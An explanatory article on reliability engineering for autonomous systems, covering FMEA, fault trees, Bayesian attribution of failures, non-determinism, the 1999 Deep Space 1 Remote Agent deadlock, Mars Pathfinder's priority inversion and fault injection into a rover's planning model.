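# Predicting the consequences of faults in autonomous systems and tracing failures back to their causes

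## Faults, errors and failures, and how analysts reason between them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions. Examples include spacecraft that plan their own manoeuvres, driverless cars, and language models that run commands on a computer. These systems contain defects, and the people responsible for their safety want to know what a given defect will do, which defect caused an accident, and how likely such effects and accidents are in service, where the system will meet situations that nobody listed beforehand.

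Engineers had methods for such questions long before autonomous systems existed. They used them on missiles, reactors and aircraft, whose parts mostly behave the same way every time. A pump with a seized shaft, for example, will fail to move fluid whenever it is switched on. But a robot with a dead sensor may take a safe corridor one day and a dangerous one the next, so it is not obvious what to count as the effect of the dead sensor.

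### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, sets out definitions that a joint committee of specialists began working on in 1980. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that can lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" leave room for judgement, because an investigator has to decide how far back to trace the cause. An investigator tracing a short circuit could stop at the worn insulation, at the technician who routed the cable, or at the drawing the technician followed.

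If the distance sensor dies on a robot that carries parcels through a building, the dead sensor is a fault. If the robot's map then shows free floor where a trolley stands, the map contains an error. If the robot drives into the trolley, that is a failure. A fault does not always lead to a failure. The sensor can be dead for a week while the robot sits in its charger, and the fault is *dormant* until it produces an error. An error can also disappear, because the robot never uses that part of the map or because a reading from another sensor overwrites it. Here, *masking* means any such disappearance of an error before it has a visible effect, although Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word for cases in which designers built in redundancy for that purpose.

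The chain repeats at every scale. A sensor's failure is a fault in the robot, and the robot's failure is a fault in the delivery service that depends on it. In older engineering texts, "failure mode" usually means a way in which a part breaks, which is a fault from the standpoint of the whole system.

*Fault forecasting* means estimating how many faults a system contains, how many more will appear and what they are likely to do. Qualitative forecasting identifies and ranks the ways the system can fail, while quantitative forecasting assigns probabilities to them. Two classical analyses serve both purposes, starting from opposite ends of the chain from fault to failure.

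### Forwards from a fault

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst starts from a part and works out what happens if it fails. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, applies the method to two amplifiers in parallel, either of which can carry the signal alone. The analyst first lists the components and each one's probability of failure, here 0.001. The analyst then lists the ways each component can fail and the share of failures each way accounts for. Experience with this type of amplifier suggests that 90% of failures leave it open, so that no signal passes, 5% short-circuit it, and 28 rarer modes account for the last 5%.

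The analyst then works out how each mode, on its own, affects the whole system. An amplifier that fails open does no harm while the other one works, but one that shorts brings the system down. Nobody knows exactly what the 28 rarer modes do, so the analyst counts them all as critical. Each amplifier contributes two critical entries of 0.001 × 0.05, and the four entries total 0.0002. A cruder method that treats every component failure as fatal gives 0.002, ten times as high, because it ignores the different effects of the modes.

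For the parcel robot that knowledge is hard to write down. Suppose that with its sensor dead the robot chooses among three routes, with these probabilities:

| Route | Probability that the robot picks it | Chance of a collision on it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The fault leads to a collision with probability 0 + 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.022. Calling it "non-critical" is therefore false, but an analyst who follows the cautious rule and writes "critical" overstates the danger by a factor of about 45. Ten elevenths of the risk comes from the route that the robot takes least often.

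An engineer can also test the robot instead of calculating, by disabling the sensor on purpose (*fault injection*) and sending the robot out. With the same figures, the probability of seeing no collision in a single run is 0.978, so the engineer needs 135 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Backwards from a failure

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with the failure, called the top event, and looks for its causes. The rule Vesely and colleagues emphasize most is to work in small steps. The analyst writes down the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the top event, then treats each cause as a new event to explain. Causes are joined with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the event, and with an AND gate if all of them are needed. The analyst stops at basic events, usually component failures, which they have decided not to break down further.

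Their small example has a unit A that sends a signal to B and C, either of which can pass it to D, which sends it on to E. The top event is "no signal to E". Its immediate cause is "no output from D", which has two possible causes: D receives a signal but fails to pass it on, or D receives nothing. An analyst who went directly from the top event to "D receives nothing" would miss the possibility that D itself has failed. D receives nothing only if B and C both send nothing, so an AND gate joins those two events. B sends nothing if it has failed or if it has received nothing from A, and the same holds for C.

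An analyst can read the minimal cut sets off the finished tree. These are the smallest combinations of basic events that suffice for the top event. Apart from a missing input to A, they are "A breaks", "D breaks", and "B and C both break". If each unit breaks independently with probability 0.001, the first two together contribute about 0.002 to the probability of the top event and the third contributes 0.000001, so spending money on improving B would barely reduce that probability.

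According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from using quantitative analysis. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

A tree shows how a failure *can* come about. To say which cause was at work in a particular case, the investigator also needs to know how common each cause is. Suppose the parcel robot's sensor is dead on 1% of missions, and that with a working sensor it still collides on one mission in a thousand. Out of 100,000 missions, 1,000 run with the dead sensor and produce 22 collisions; the other 99,000 produce 99. A collision therefore points to the dead sensor with probability 22/121, or about 0.18. In symbols, with F for the fault and K for a collision:

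P(F | K) = P(K | F) P(F) / [P(K | F) P(F) + P(K | not F) P(not F)] = 0.00022 / (0.00022 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.18

The dead sensor makes a collision 22 times as likely, but more than four in five collisions happen when the sensor is working. An analyst who opens the robot and finds the sensor dead knows that the fault was present, but can't be quite sure that it caused this collision, because that depends on what the robot would have done with a working sensor.

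### What both analyses take for granted

Both methods need a list of possible faults, but Vesely and colleagues call it impossible to identify every failure mode in a system of any complexity, and say that a fault tree includes only the faults its analyst found most credible. They illustrate the danger of forgetting this with an analyst who considers only events with probabilities around one in a thousand. Duplicating the system's parts lowers the calculated risk to one in a million, but the events the analyst left out, with probabilities of one in ten thousand, now dominate the actual risk. They remark that when a calculation yields 10⁻¹⁶, the system is going to fail in some way that nobody considered.

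Both methods also need a stable link from fault to effect. The row for a shorted amplifier is useful because a shorted amplifier will behave the same way next year. To give a numerical answer, both methods also need measurable probabilities, such as the amplifier's 90% and 5%, which in practice come from counting failures among many similar parts.

Amplifiers satisfy these conditions tolerably well. A part that makes decisions satisfies them much less well.

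### What a decision mechanism changes

In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that selects and carries out actions through planning, supervising its own plans, recognizing its situation or diagnosing its own state, sometimes with learning added. The *decision mechanism*, which selects the actions, consists of knowledge and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. In the parcel robot, the knowledge includes the map and some account of what each movement achieves and what resources it uses, and the procedure searches possible routes.

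A decision procedure is *sound* if its conclusions are true whenever the system's assumptions are true, *complete* if it eventually reaches every true conclusion, and *tractable* if the time and memory it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Planning problems are often too hard to solve tractably, so designers give up some soundness or completeness and use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten the search. Even a fully sound planner can plan a route into a wall if its map is wrong, because soundness guarantees true conclusions only when the assumptions are true.

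The faults of an autonomous system are hard to list completely. Lussier and colleagues attribute them to wrong or missing knowledge, compromises that designers made for speed, and mistakes in the design or programming of the decision procedure. An amplifier has thirty failure modes, whereas a map can be wrong in any of its entries or any combination of them. A heuristic that nearly always works is hardly a defect in the ordinary sense, since an engineer chose it knowingly. Lussier and colleagues also try to separate faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, from difficulties in its surroundings, such as an unexpected obstacle. They admit that the two are not always easy to tell apart in practice, especially with sensors. For example, a camera that produces no usable image may be broken or facing the sun.

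Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* lists sources of uncertainty, including models that omit details or become outdated, goals that interfere with each other, and people who behave unpredictably. By its account, many complex systems are used in environments with too many variables for anyone to describe fully.

Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, show where autonomous systems differ by comparing how accidents happen in different types of system. Each type involves sensing the environment, understanding it, deciding and acting. In a human-controlled system, a person interprets the environment and decides what to do. In traditional software, the program processes the information, and either a person makes the decision or the program follows rules that a person wrote at design time. An autonomous system,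 in the case they study, builds its own model of the environment and uses it to determine the best action without human supervision.

They argue that without a human operator, no one is there to handle unforeseen situations with general knowledge and common sense. The safety of decisions, which used to depend on training, procedures and supervision, now needs engineering analysis, just as brakes do. They do not think this holds everywhere, and expect the classical techniques to work reasonably well for an automated passenger railway, which runs in surroundings that its operators control.

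Their own method, Decision Safety Analysis, shows how a row of an FMEA table changes when the system makes a decision between the fault and its effect. They tried it on delivery robots in a university building. For each decision a robot must make, the analyst lists the options and combines them with the true state of the world and the robot's beliefs about it. Suppose there is a blind corner ahead, with an object in the path, and the robot does not know about the corner. This error can have four outcomes, depending on what the robot decides. If it keeps its speed, the outcome is hazardous. If it slows down, the outcome is still hazardous, though perhaps less severe. If it takes another route, it is safe, and if it stops and waits, it is safe but inefficient.

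The exercise produced 32 safety requirements. Osborne and colleagues also ran an analysis of every logical step of the same task, which came to 834 lines and added no requirement for the robots. This is decent evidence that focusing on decision points saves work, though it comes from one robot system in one controllable building. The table lists the options a robot could choose but does not estimate how often it will choose each one. For the parcel robot, it would list routes A, B and C but not their probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

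### Where the variation comes from

Those three numbers presuppose *non-determinism*, meaning that the system can behave differently on another run with the same recorded inputs. Non-determinism has several sources, most of which do not involve randomness.

One is timing, because programs usually run several strands of work, called threads, side by side, and the result can depend on which thread reaches a shared piece of data first. An unlucky order of threads stopped a controller aboard the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in 1999. Deadlines have a similar effect. Applied Intuition, a company that sells simulation software, describes an imaginary driving program that has 10 milliseconds for each update and reuses its previous command when it misses the limit. Its developers have seen identical results in thousands of runs and concluded that it is deterministic. After they install a new perception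 module, the car drives into the path of an oncoming vehicle during a simulated left turn.

Random search is another source of variation between runs. A planner that cannot examine every route may try a random sample and keep the best. Rounding can also contribute, because it can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may combine them in whatever order they arrive, and in a language model the tiny differences that result can change which word it produces. A system that learns from each run is slightly different by the next one. The surroundings also never repeat exactly, since the light changes or someone moves the trolley.

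It helps to distinguish randomness from sensitivity to small changes in input. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that randomized path planning in driving software is inherently non-deterministic, while other algorithms are brittle and can fail dramatically after a subtle variation in the data. A brittle algorithm gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input. But if it switches from route A to route C when a reading changes in the fourth decimal place, and the log keeps only two decimals, an investigator will see identical readings for two runs that took different routes.

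Whether a behaviour meets the definition therefore depends heavily on what was recorded. If engineers restore the machine's complete state and the behaviour repeats, the variation came from sensitivity, and a more detailed log could in principle have shown what changed the decision. If the behaviour still varies, they can only count how often each outcome occurs. Most "random" planners fall between these cases, since they draw their numbers from a formula with a starting value, the seed, and become repeatable once engineers log the seed.

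Software faults were sensitive to operating conditions long before systems became autonomous. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault *elusive* when engineers cannot systematically reproduce the conditions that activate it, and they judge that most design faults left in large, complex software are elusive.

Koopman and Wagner point out in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that non-deterministic algorithms produce tests that nobody can repeat. Fixing the random seed makes a test repeatable, but every repeat then follows the same random choices. A tester who fixes the parcel robot's seed has a 70% chance of getting route A, in which case every repeat will show the dead sensor doing no harm, and no other route will be tested.

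### Whether the classical analyses survive

Specialists disagree about how much of this the older methods can handle. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that FMEA looks for defects in components and misses failures that emerge from the whole system, and that hardware techniques can't measure the dependability of machine-learning models because the models are non-deterministic and so large. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) instead extends FMEA into an "AI-FMEA", which records causes, observable signals and controls for each failure mode. It also adds failures of planning and action for systems that act on their own, and allows one cause to contribute to failures at several levels.

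The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they want to use the FMEA table for different purposes. When a system makes decisions, FMEA is still nearly as useful for asking systematically what could go wrong and what would reveal it, but it is much less useful as a calculation.

The calculation can still account for chance. Vesely and colleagues used a form of the INHIBIT gate for a cause that is necessary for an effect but only sometimes produces it. The analyst writes beside the gate how often the effect follows, which for the parcel robot could be 0.022. But that figure describes how one planner behaves in one building, and a software update or a busier corridor would change it.

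Another of their rules, the "No Miracles Rule", has a more serious problem. It forbids analysts to count on a second breakdown to stop the first from spreading. If a component would pass the fault along when functioning normally, they must assume that it does. This works when a component has only one normal behavior. But the parcel robot's planner is functioning normally whether it picks route A, which stops the fault from having any effect, or route C, so the rule doesn't determine which route to assume.

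Manufacturers can estimate the probability of a dead sensor by counting failures, but the 0.2 for route C depends on who walks there, at what hour and with what kind of trolley. Avižienis and colleagues use *coverage* to mean how well the situations in an analysis represent those the system will encounter in service. They think that checking coverage precisely would take more knowledge of the system's use than anyone generally has. They also wrote that there was no accepted basis in probability theory for safety in the face of accidental design faults.

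Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a collision on route C is between 0.05 and 0.5. The forward answer then ranges from 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.007 to 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.052. The backward answer also becomes a range, even if every other number is exact. The probability that a collision traces back to the dead sensor is between 0.07 and 0.34. An investigator would look elsewhere first at the lower end of that range, but would seriously consider the sensor at the upper end.

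*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) offers a more refined way to carry such ignorance through a calculation. It replaces a single probability with a fuzzy number, which gives every candidate value a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1. For route C, the engineers might give 0.2 a degree of 1, falling linearly to 0 at 0.05 and 0.5. The calculation then slices the fuzzy number at chosen degrees, and each slice is an ordinary interval. At degree 0.5, route C's chance lies between 0.125 and 0.35, and the forward answer between 0.0145 and 0.037. According to the paper, earlier fuzzy methods often defined the unreliability of the whole system loosely or ad hoc, which makes their results unfit for safety decisions. A careful definition fixes this, but the shape of the fuzzy number still comes from the engineers' opinion of route C, and only data from route C can narrow that fuzzy number.

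## Deep Space 1, 1999: a spacecraft controller that stopped

In May 1999 NASA handed control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 to the Remote Agent, a program that made its own plans. NASA had launched the spacecraft the previous October to test twelve new technologies, including the Remote Agent, which came from its Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Operators sent the program goals, such as an hour of navigation work every day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine, instead of the usual list of commands with a time for each.

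*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the controller's three parts. The *planner* searches for a schedule of activities that meets the goals and obeys the rules in its model of the spacecraft, such as taking no pictures while the engine is thrusting. The *executive* breaks each activity into commands and sends them, running many threads in parallel. The *diagnosis* part, Livingstone, predicts what the sensors should read after each command. If the readings differ, it works out which component has most probably broken and proposes a repair. If a camera won't switch off, for example, the executive first tries the repairs that Livingstone proposes. If they all fail, it drops the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan from the planner.

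### Testing on the ground

The team tested the Remote Agent on six kinds of platform, from ordinary workstations to a JPL testbed with spare flight hardware. On the workstations, a simulated clock let them run a six-day scenario in less than an hour, whereas ten tests on one of the most realistic platforms took four weeks. So they ran hundreds of variations on the faster platforms and only 22 different tests on the three platforms most like the spacecraft. They expected results from the faster platforms to carry over because the Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of message with the rest of the flight software on every platform. That reasoning is sound for the content of the messages but doesn't cover when each one arrives.

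Late in the project, Bernard and colleagues discovered that the planner sometimes failed to find a plan in time. A new plan could become necessary at any second of the two-day flight scenario, which gave 172,800 possible starting times. They used the planner's model to identify 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at and around them. They found two more bugs and concluded that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of the starting times, a total of about 14 minutes over the two days.

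The team did nothing comparable for the executive's threads. Most of its formal tests checked the models of the spacecraft, and it relied on the same runs to test the software underneath.

### The flight

At 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday 17 May, a message from the spacecraft confirmed that the Remote Agent was in control. The planner began its first plan and soon alarmed the team by abandoning partial plans and starting again much more often than it had the day before, in a ground test under conditions they believed to be identical. The planner turned out to be using a different list of target asteroids, because the file on the spacecraft did not match the one on the ground. Someone who didn't know that the files differed might well have attributed the difference in behavior to non-determinism.

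The team also injected a planned fault by feeding the Remote Agent false sensor readings that imitated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. The Remote Agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a second plan that left it on. It photographed the asteroids, turned the spacecraft and started the ion engine.

Early on Tuesday the executive stopped issuing commands. At around 7:00 am the operators noticed that the engine was still running when it should have shut down. The spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, reports that the operators requested more information about the program's state before doing anything that might change it, and that some of the answers contained clues. Late that afternoon they ended the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives met. A back-up command that the Remote Agent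 had issued when it started the engine shut the engine down.

By then the team had identified the cause. Overnight they designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives, and the Remote Agent ran it on Friday 21 May. According to Rayman, it correctly handled three more simulated faults: a hung electronics unit, a failed sensor and a thruster stuck closed.

On Friday a real fault occurred as well. A message confirming one of the engine's preparatory steps never reached the Remote Agent, so its record of the engine's state was wrong and it skipped the planned thrusting. The team knew that the message had disappeared somewhere between the flight software and the Remote Agent, and that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. But nine months later Bernard and colleagues still had not determined why the message disappeared. They had traced Tuesday's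 failure to particular lines of code in less than a day.

### How two threads came to wait for each other

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, print the faulty lines. Two threads, here called A and B, take turns. B signals event 1 when it has something for A, and A signals event 2 when it has finished its part. Each event has a counter that goes up by one at every signal, and A keeps a saved copy of event 1's counter from its previous turn. A repeats four steps:

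1. Compare the saved number with the current counter.
2. If they are equal, nothing new has happened, so wait for event 1. If they differ, skip the wait.
3. Save the current counter.
4. Signal event 2, and go back to step 1.

The comparison exists so that A won't go to sleep when a signal has arrived while it was busy. But a signal wakes only a thread that is already waiting. Suppose that the saved number and the counter are both 5, and that the processor switches from A to B just after the comparison:

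| Moment | Thread A | Thread B | Counter of event 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares 5 with 5 and finds nothing new | Is working | 5 |
| 2 | Pauses | Signals event 1 | 6 |
| 3 | Pauses | Starts waiting for event 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Starts waiting for event 1 | Is waiting | 6 |

A is now waiting for a signal that has already been sent. B is waiting for event 2, which A will signal only after waking. Neither can ever resume, a condition called *deadlock*.

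If B signals before the comparison, A finds 5 and 6, skips the wait and carries on. If B signals after A has started waiting, the signal wakes A. The fault is in the code on every run, but it stays dormant unless the signal arrives between the comparison and the start of the wait, which are neighbouring instructions. The remedy is a *critical section*, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to another thread. Putting the comparison and the start of the wait in one critical section prevents the signal from arriving between them.

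Havelund and colleagues report that the deadlock never occurred in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed, but it occurred within 24 hours in flight. Testers can't control when the processor switches threads, so a test repeated a thousand times may run in one of the two harmless orders every time.

### Checking every order

Two years before the flight, Havelund's group had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive. They used SPIN, a *model checker*, which examines every order in which the threads of a simplified program can take their steps. A *state* records how far each thread has got and the value of each variable. From the starting state, the checker tries each thread's next step in turn, stores every new state it reaches, and repeats this from each new state until no more appear. If a state or sequence of states breaks a rule the analysts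 have written, the checker prints the steps that led to it.

Storing states saves a lot of work because many orders pass through the same states. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. But each thread can only be at one of eleven points, so there are 121 combinations of positions, multiplied by the number of combinations of values the variables can take.

The 1997 study examined the part of the executive that stops tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needs a certain condition, such as the camera being on, reserves it in a table, and a background program compares the table with the state of the spacecraft. If the two match, the program checks whether anything has changed in the meantime and, if not, sleeps until something does. SPIN found a sequence in which a change arrived between that last check and the sleep, so the program missed it. The researchers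 proposed a critical section to prevent this. They found five errors, four of which depended on threads interleaving in unexpected ways. The programmers thought that testing would probably not have revealed them.

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks and checking it took about one more week, but SPIN itself ran for only half a second to 20 seconds, exploring between 3,000 and 200,000 states depending on the version of the model. The researchers reduced roughly 3,000 lines of the executive's code to 500 by keeping only a few tasks and conditions and dropping most details unrelated to the table. They did not prove that the shorter version preserved every error, and they acknowledge that they may have left some out. But the simplification caused no false alarms, since every error they found in the model was also in the real code.

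The study could not have caught the fault that stopped the executive in flight, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. In addition, the study was meant to evaluate the method, and the group had neither the mandate nor the resources to check the whole executive.

After the flight, the same group tested whether their tools could have exposed the deadlock. They received the source code on the Friday of the second run, knowing only that the failure involved communication between the planner and executive processes. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed these to the others on Saturday without revealing which ones they suspected. By Sunday morning the second group had an abstract model in Java. A program called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which reported the deadlock.

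This is impressive, but members of both groups had recognized the pattern from 1997, and everyone knew to look for a deadlock-like failure. The weekend's work shows how quickly a model checker can confirm a suspicion, while the 1997 study is better evidence that it can find an error nobody suspects. Checking one part of the program in that study took about three months of one person's work.

Even with a perfect model, SPIN could have proved only that a fatal order of events was possible. The project also needed to know that week how often the processor would produce that order, which SPIN doesn't estimate.

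### The chance of a second deadlock

The team wrote a patch as soon as they found the cause, but the project's managers declined to send it. Bernard and colleagues explain that nobody had tested the patch enough to trust it, and that experience on the ground testbeds suggested the deadlock was very unlikely to recur during a six-hour run.

The first reason was established practice. From January 1999, a board had to approve every change to the Remote Agent, and it rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each change altered a program that had already passed its tests, and there was less and less time to repeat those tests. The board often preferred to leave a bug in place and restrict the scenario to avoid triggering it. Restricting the scenario did not help with the deadlock, because operators could choose the goals and the starting time but not the microsecond at which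 one thread gave way to another.

More testing would not have shown that the patch fixed the deadlock either, only whether it broke something else. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes a developer who said the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. If the unpatched version could pass 3,000 runs, a pass by the patched version would be almost no evidence that the patch worked.

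The second reason is harder to accept, because the same ground experience would have supported the same low estimate on Monday morning, and by Tuesday the executive had deadlocked. A single deadlock allows very different estimates, depending on which earlier operation counts as comparable. The figures below assume that the deadlock is equally likely in every run or every hour of the kind counted, and that the flight lasted about 20 hours before the operators noticed the problem.

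| What counts as comparable | Deadlocks | Amount of running | Chance in a six-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, on the ground or in flight | 1 | About 3,000 runs | 0.03% |
| Hours on the flight testbed and in flight | 1 | About 320 hours | 2% |
| Hours in flight only | 1 | About 20 hours | 26% |

The first row counts a short simulation on a workstation as equal to six hours in space, which is hard to defend. The choice between the other two rows depends on whether the spacecraft differed from the testbed in a way that affected the threads. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which threads run is very sensitive to the operating system and to what other tasks are running, and they think this explains why the deadlock appeared only in flight. The hours alone hardly prove this, because if the deadlock had been equally likely in all 320 hours, a single occurrence would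 still have had a one in sixteen chance of falling in the 20 flight hours.

Knowing the mechanism could in principle allow a better estimate. Suppose that the dangerous gap lasts 10 microseconds, that the threads exchange signals once a second, and that B's signal is equally likely to arrive at any moment in that second. The chance of deadlock is then one in 100,000 per exchange, and about 19% over the 21,600 exchanges in six hours. These numbers are invented, and the weakest assumption is that all arrival times are equally likely. B acts in response to A, so its signals probably arrive after a fairly regular delay. If they normally arrive well outside the gap, the deadlock may never occur on a testbed, but a slightly different processor load could shift their arrival close to the gap and make deadlock common.

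The planner's 0.5% had a firmer basis, because the engineers knew the starting times at which its behaviour would change. After the second run, Rayman wrote that analysis had shown the deadlock risk to be acceptable, but he gave no figure.

The decision was reasonable even if the estimate was poor. The first deadlock had not harmed the spacecraft, and a single command from the ground could disable the Remote Agent completely. The team had also tested a procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives if the executive stopped again. Even with a one-in-four chance of another deadlock, the team was therefore probably risking only a partly completed experiment, whereas a hasty patch could have gone wrong in ways nobody had examined. The executive didn't deadlock on Friday, but this is only weak evidence for the low estimate, because even the last row of the table gives Friday's run a 74%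 chance of finishing without a deadlock.

### The Mars Pathfinder resets

JPL had met a similar problem two years earlier. Mars Pathfinder landed in July 1997, and within days its computer began to restart itself. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997), by the leader of Pathfinder's software team, explains why. Medium-priority tasks interrupted a low-priority task that handled weather data while it held a lock on a shared resource. A high-priority task that distributed data then needed the same lock, so it had to wait for the weather task, which could not run until the medium-priority tasks had finished. Engineers call this *priority inversion*. Another task checked eight times a second whether the distribution was complete, and when it was not, the computer restarted and dropped the rest of the day's activities.

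The engineers had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* (Jones, 1997) reports a talk in which an executive of the operating system's supplier said the engineers had dismissed it as probably a "hardware glitch". Reeves disputes that they thought it unimportant. By his account, they gave it a lower priority than the landing software, knowing that the spacecraft could recover from a restart, and ran out of time.

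The inversion occurred only when the weather instrument was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were busy. Before launch, the team had tested up to what they considered the best case for data rates and scientific activity, but the actual levels on Mars were higher. After the restarts, they repeated the spacecraft's activities in the laboratory, used a tool to record every relevant event, and reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours. They then changed a setting so that a task holding the lock temporarily receives the priority of the task waiting for the lock. They tested the change extensively and sent it to the spacecraft.

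The Deep Space 1 team had to rely on reading the code because they had no test that the old software failed and the new software could pass. The Pathfinder team had such a test because they could recreate the heavy load that made their failure likely.

Reading the code can be enough to identify a cause, even when nobody reproduces the failure. Cummings (2010), in *Haven't found that software glitch, Toyota?*, describes another Pathfinder bug, which appeared once in ground testing. A colleague had added a check that the result of a simple calculation was even, as it had to be, and one day the check failed. The team repeated the calculation many thousands of times without seeing the failure again. The only explanation they could think of was that an interruption had arrived at exactly the wrong microsecond and the operating system had then lost track of a carried digit. They examined the operating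 system's code with its supplier and found that bug.

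## Injecting faults into the planning model of a rover

The Remote Agent stopped because of a fault in the code that carried out its plans. A planner with correct code can still fail if its planning model is wrong, as the parcel robot's map can be. In 2007, researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, reported experiments in which they put faults into the planning model of a simulated rover and recorded which goals it still achieved.

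The rover used a planner called IxTeT, which has two parts (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, *Tolerance of Design Faults*, 2011). The *domain model* lists the objects in the robot's world, the actions it can take and the constraints on them. The *engine* searches for a plan by assigning values to variables, such as the start time of each action. It works step by step, checking that every constraint still holds, until the plan reaches the goals. The model therefore determines which plans the engine can find. If the model allows 10 seconds for a drive that takes 30, the engine can produce a schedule that satisfies every constraint in the model but that the rover cannot follow.

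### Where the faults lie

The Toulouse group sorts the faults of a decision mechanism by their location. Wrong entries in the model, such as the 10-second drive, and poor heuristics are faults in *knowledge*, while mistakes in the engine are faults in *inference*. Faults in the *exchange between components* arise when two programs each work as intended but interpret the data they exchange differently, for example when one sends distances in metres and the other reads them as centimetres. The lost message on Deep Space 1 also belongs in this category.

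The distinction matters because a laboratory can use one engine on many robots, and each robot is another chance to find the engine's bugs. But a new robot or a new kind of mission usually needs new entries in the model, which nobody has tried before.

Lussier and colleagues describe a checker in the LAAS robots, between the planning layer and the modules that operate the hardware. It rejects any request that breaks rules the developers wrote in advance. This can prevent a bad plan from causing a forbidden action, but it doesn't block a bad plan that breaks no rule, such as one that sends the rover to the wrong rock.

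### Recognizing a wrong plan

On the Airbus A320, each flight control computer runs two differently written programs on the same inputs. If their results diverge, the computer disconnects its output and another computer takes over. The comparison is informative because both programs should move the control surfaces in practically the same way for a given stick position and aircraft state.

A rover with five rocks to photograph can visit them in 120 different orders, and several of those orders may satisfy every constraint. If one of two planners sends the rover round clockwise and the other anticlockwise, both may be right. Powell and colleagues therefore ruled out both comparing plans and voting among several planners.

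That leaves judging each plan by itself, and they list four ways to do it. A timer catches a planner that searches for too long. A plan analyser checks a finished plan before the robot starts on it. A failure detector detects during the mission that an action has not worked. A goal checker compares what the robot has achieved with its goals.

Only the analyser could catch a wrong plan before it does harm, but the researchers did not build one, calling its design a separate research topic. If the analyser checks plans against the planner's own model, it will approve the 10-second drive, because that plan agrees with the model. It needs another source of knowledge, which may contain the same mistake. In their survey of earlier fault-tolerant software, Powell and colleagues identify related faults, shared between alternative programs or between a program and the test that checks it, as the main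 cause of failure in such schemes.

### Two models and a coordinator

The group addressed this by giving the rover two planners with differently written models. Model1 was mature, and the laboratory had already used it on a real robot indoors and outdoors. Model2 was new and deliberately different. Model1 represents a position as a pair of coordinates, so the rover can plan a drive between any two points. Model2 uses named positions, such as the starting point or the site of a particular photograph, so it needs an extra action for a rover that has stopped somewhere without a name, typically because an earlier drive failed.

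A small program called FTplan coordinates the two planners. The researchers kept it simple because the scheme assumes that FTplan itself contains no faults. It works as follows:

1. Ask one planner for a plan and start a timer. If a plan has just failed, ask the other planner where possible.
2. If the timer runs out first, turn to the other planner.
3. If a plan arrives, carry it out and update the list of goals that remain achievable.
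4. If the plan fails or achievable goals remain, plan again from wherever the rover now is.
5. If every planner fails in turn from the same starting state, report that the mission has failed, so that the operator can put the rover into a safe state.

FTplan never permanently excludes a planner. A correct plan can fail because of something in the environment, and a planner with a faulty model may still work well in situations that don't involve the faulty entry.

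### The experiment

The researchers compared two simulated rovers. Robot1 had one planner, which used Model1, while RobotFT had both planners and FTplan. *Fault tolerant planning*, a later article on the work, explains that the robot software was real and only the hardware was simulated.

Each mission required the rover to photograph targets at given coordinates, communicate with an orbiter during fixed windows of time, and return to its starting point. The windows acted as deadlines because the rover could not reschedule them. It also met obstacles that its planner had not known about. The hardest combination had five photographs, four communication windows and five long, thin obstacles on a square 12 metres across.

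The researchers injected faults with a *mutation* tool, a program that makes small changes to a text, such as replacing one value with another. They altered Model1 on both rovers, producing 28 altered models, and left Model2 intact. With each altered model, the rover attempted four missions of increasing difficulty in each of four increasingly difficult worlds, three times per combination, for a total of 48 runs. If each rover went through the whole set, it made 1,344 runs with injected faults. At about 20 minutes a run, including preparation and data processing, that is nearly 19 days of uninterrupted work per rover.

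The three attempts accounted for timing differences between the rover's subsystems, which could change how the same mission ended. Powell and colleagues report that these differences could lead to failed tasks and missed goals even without an injected fault.

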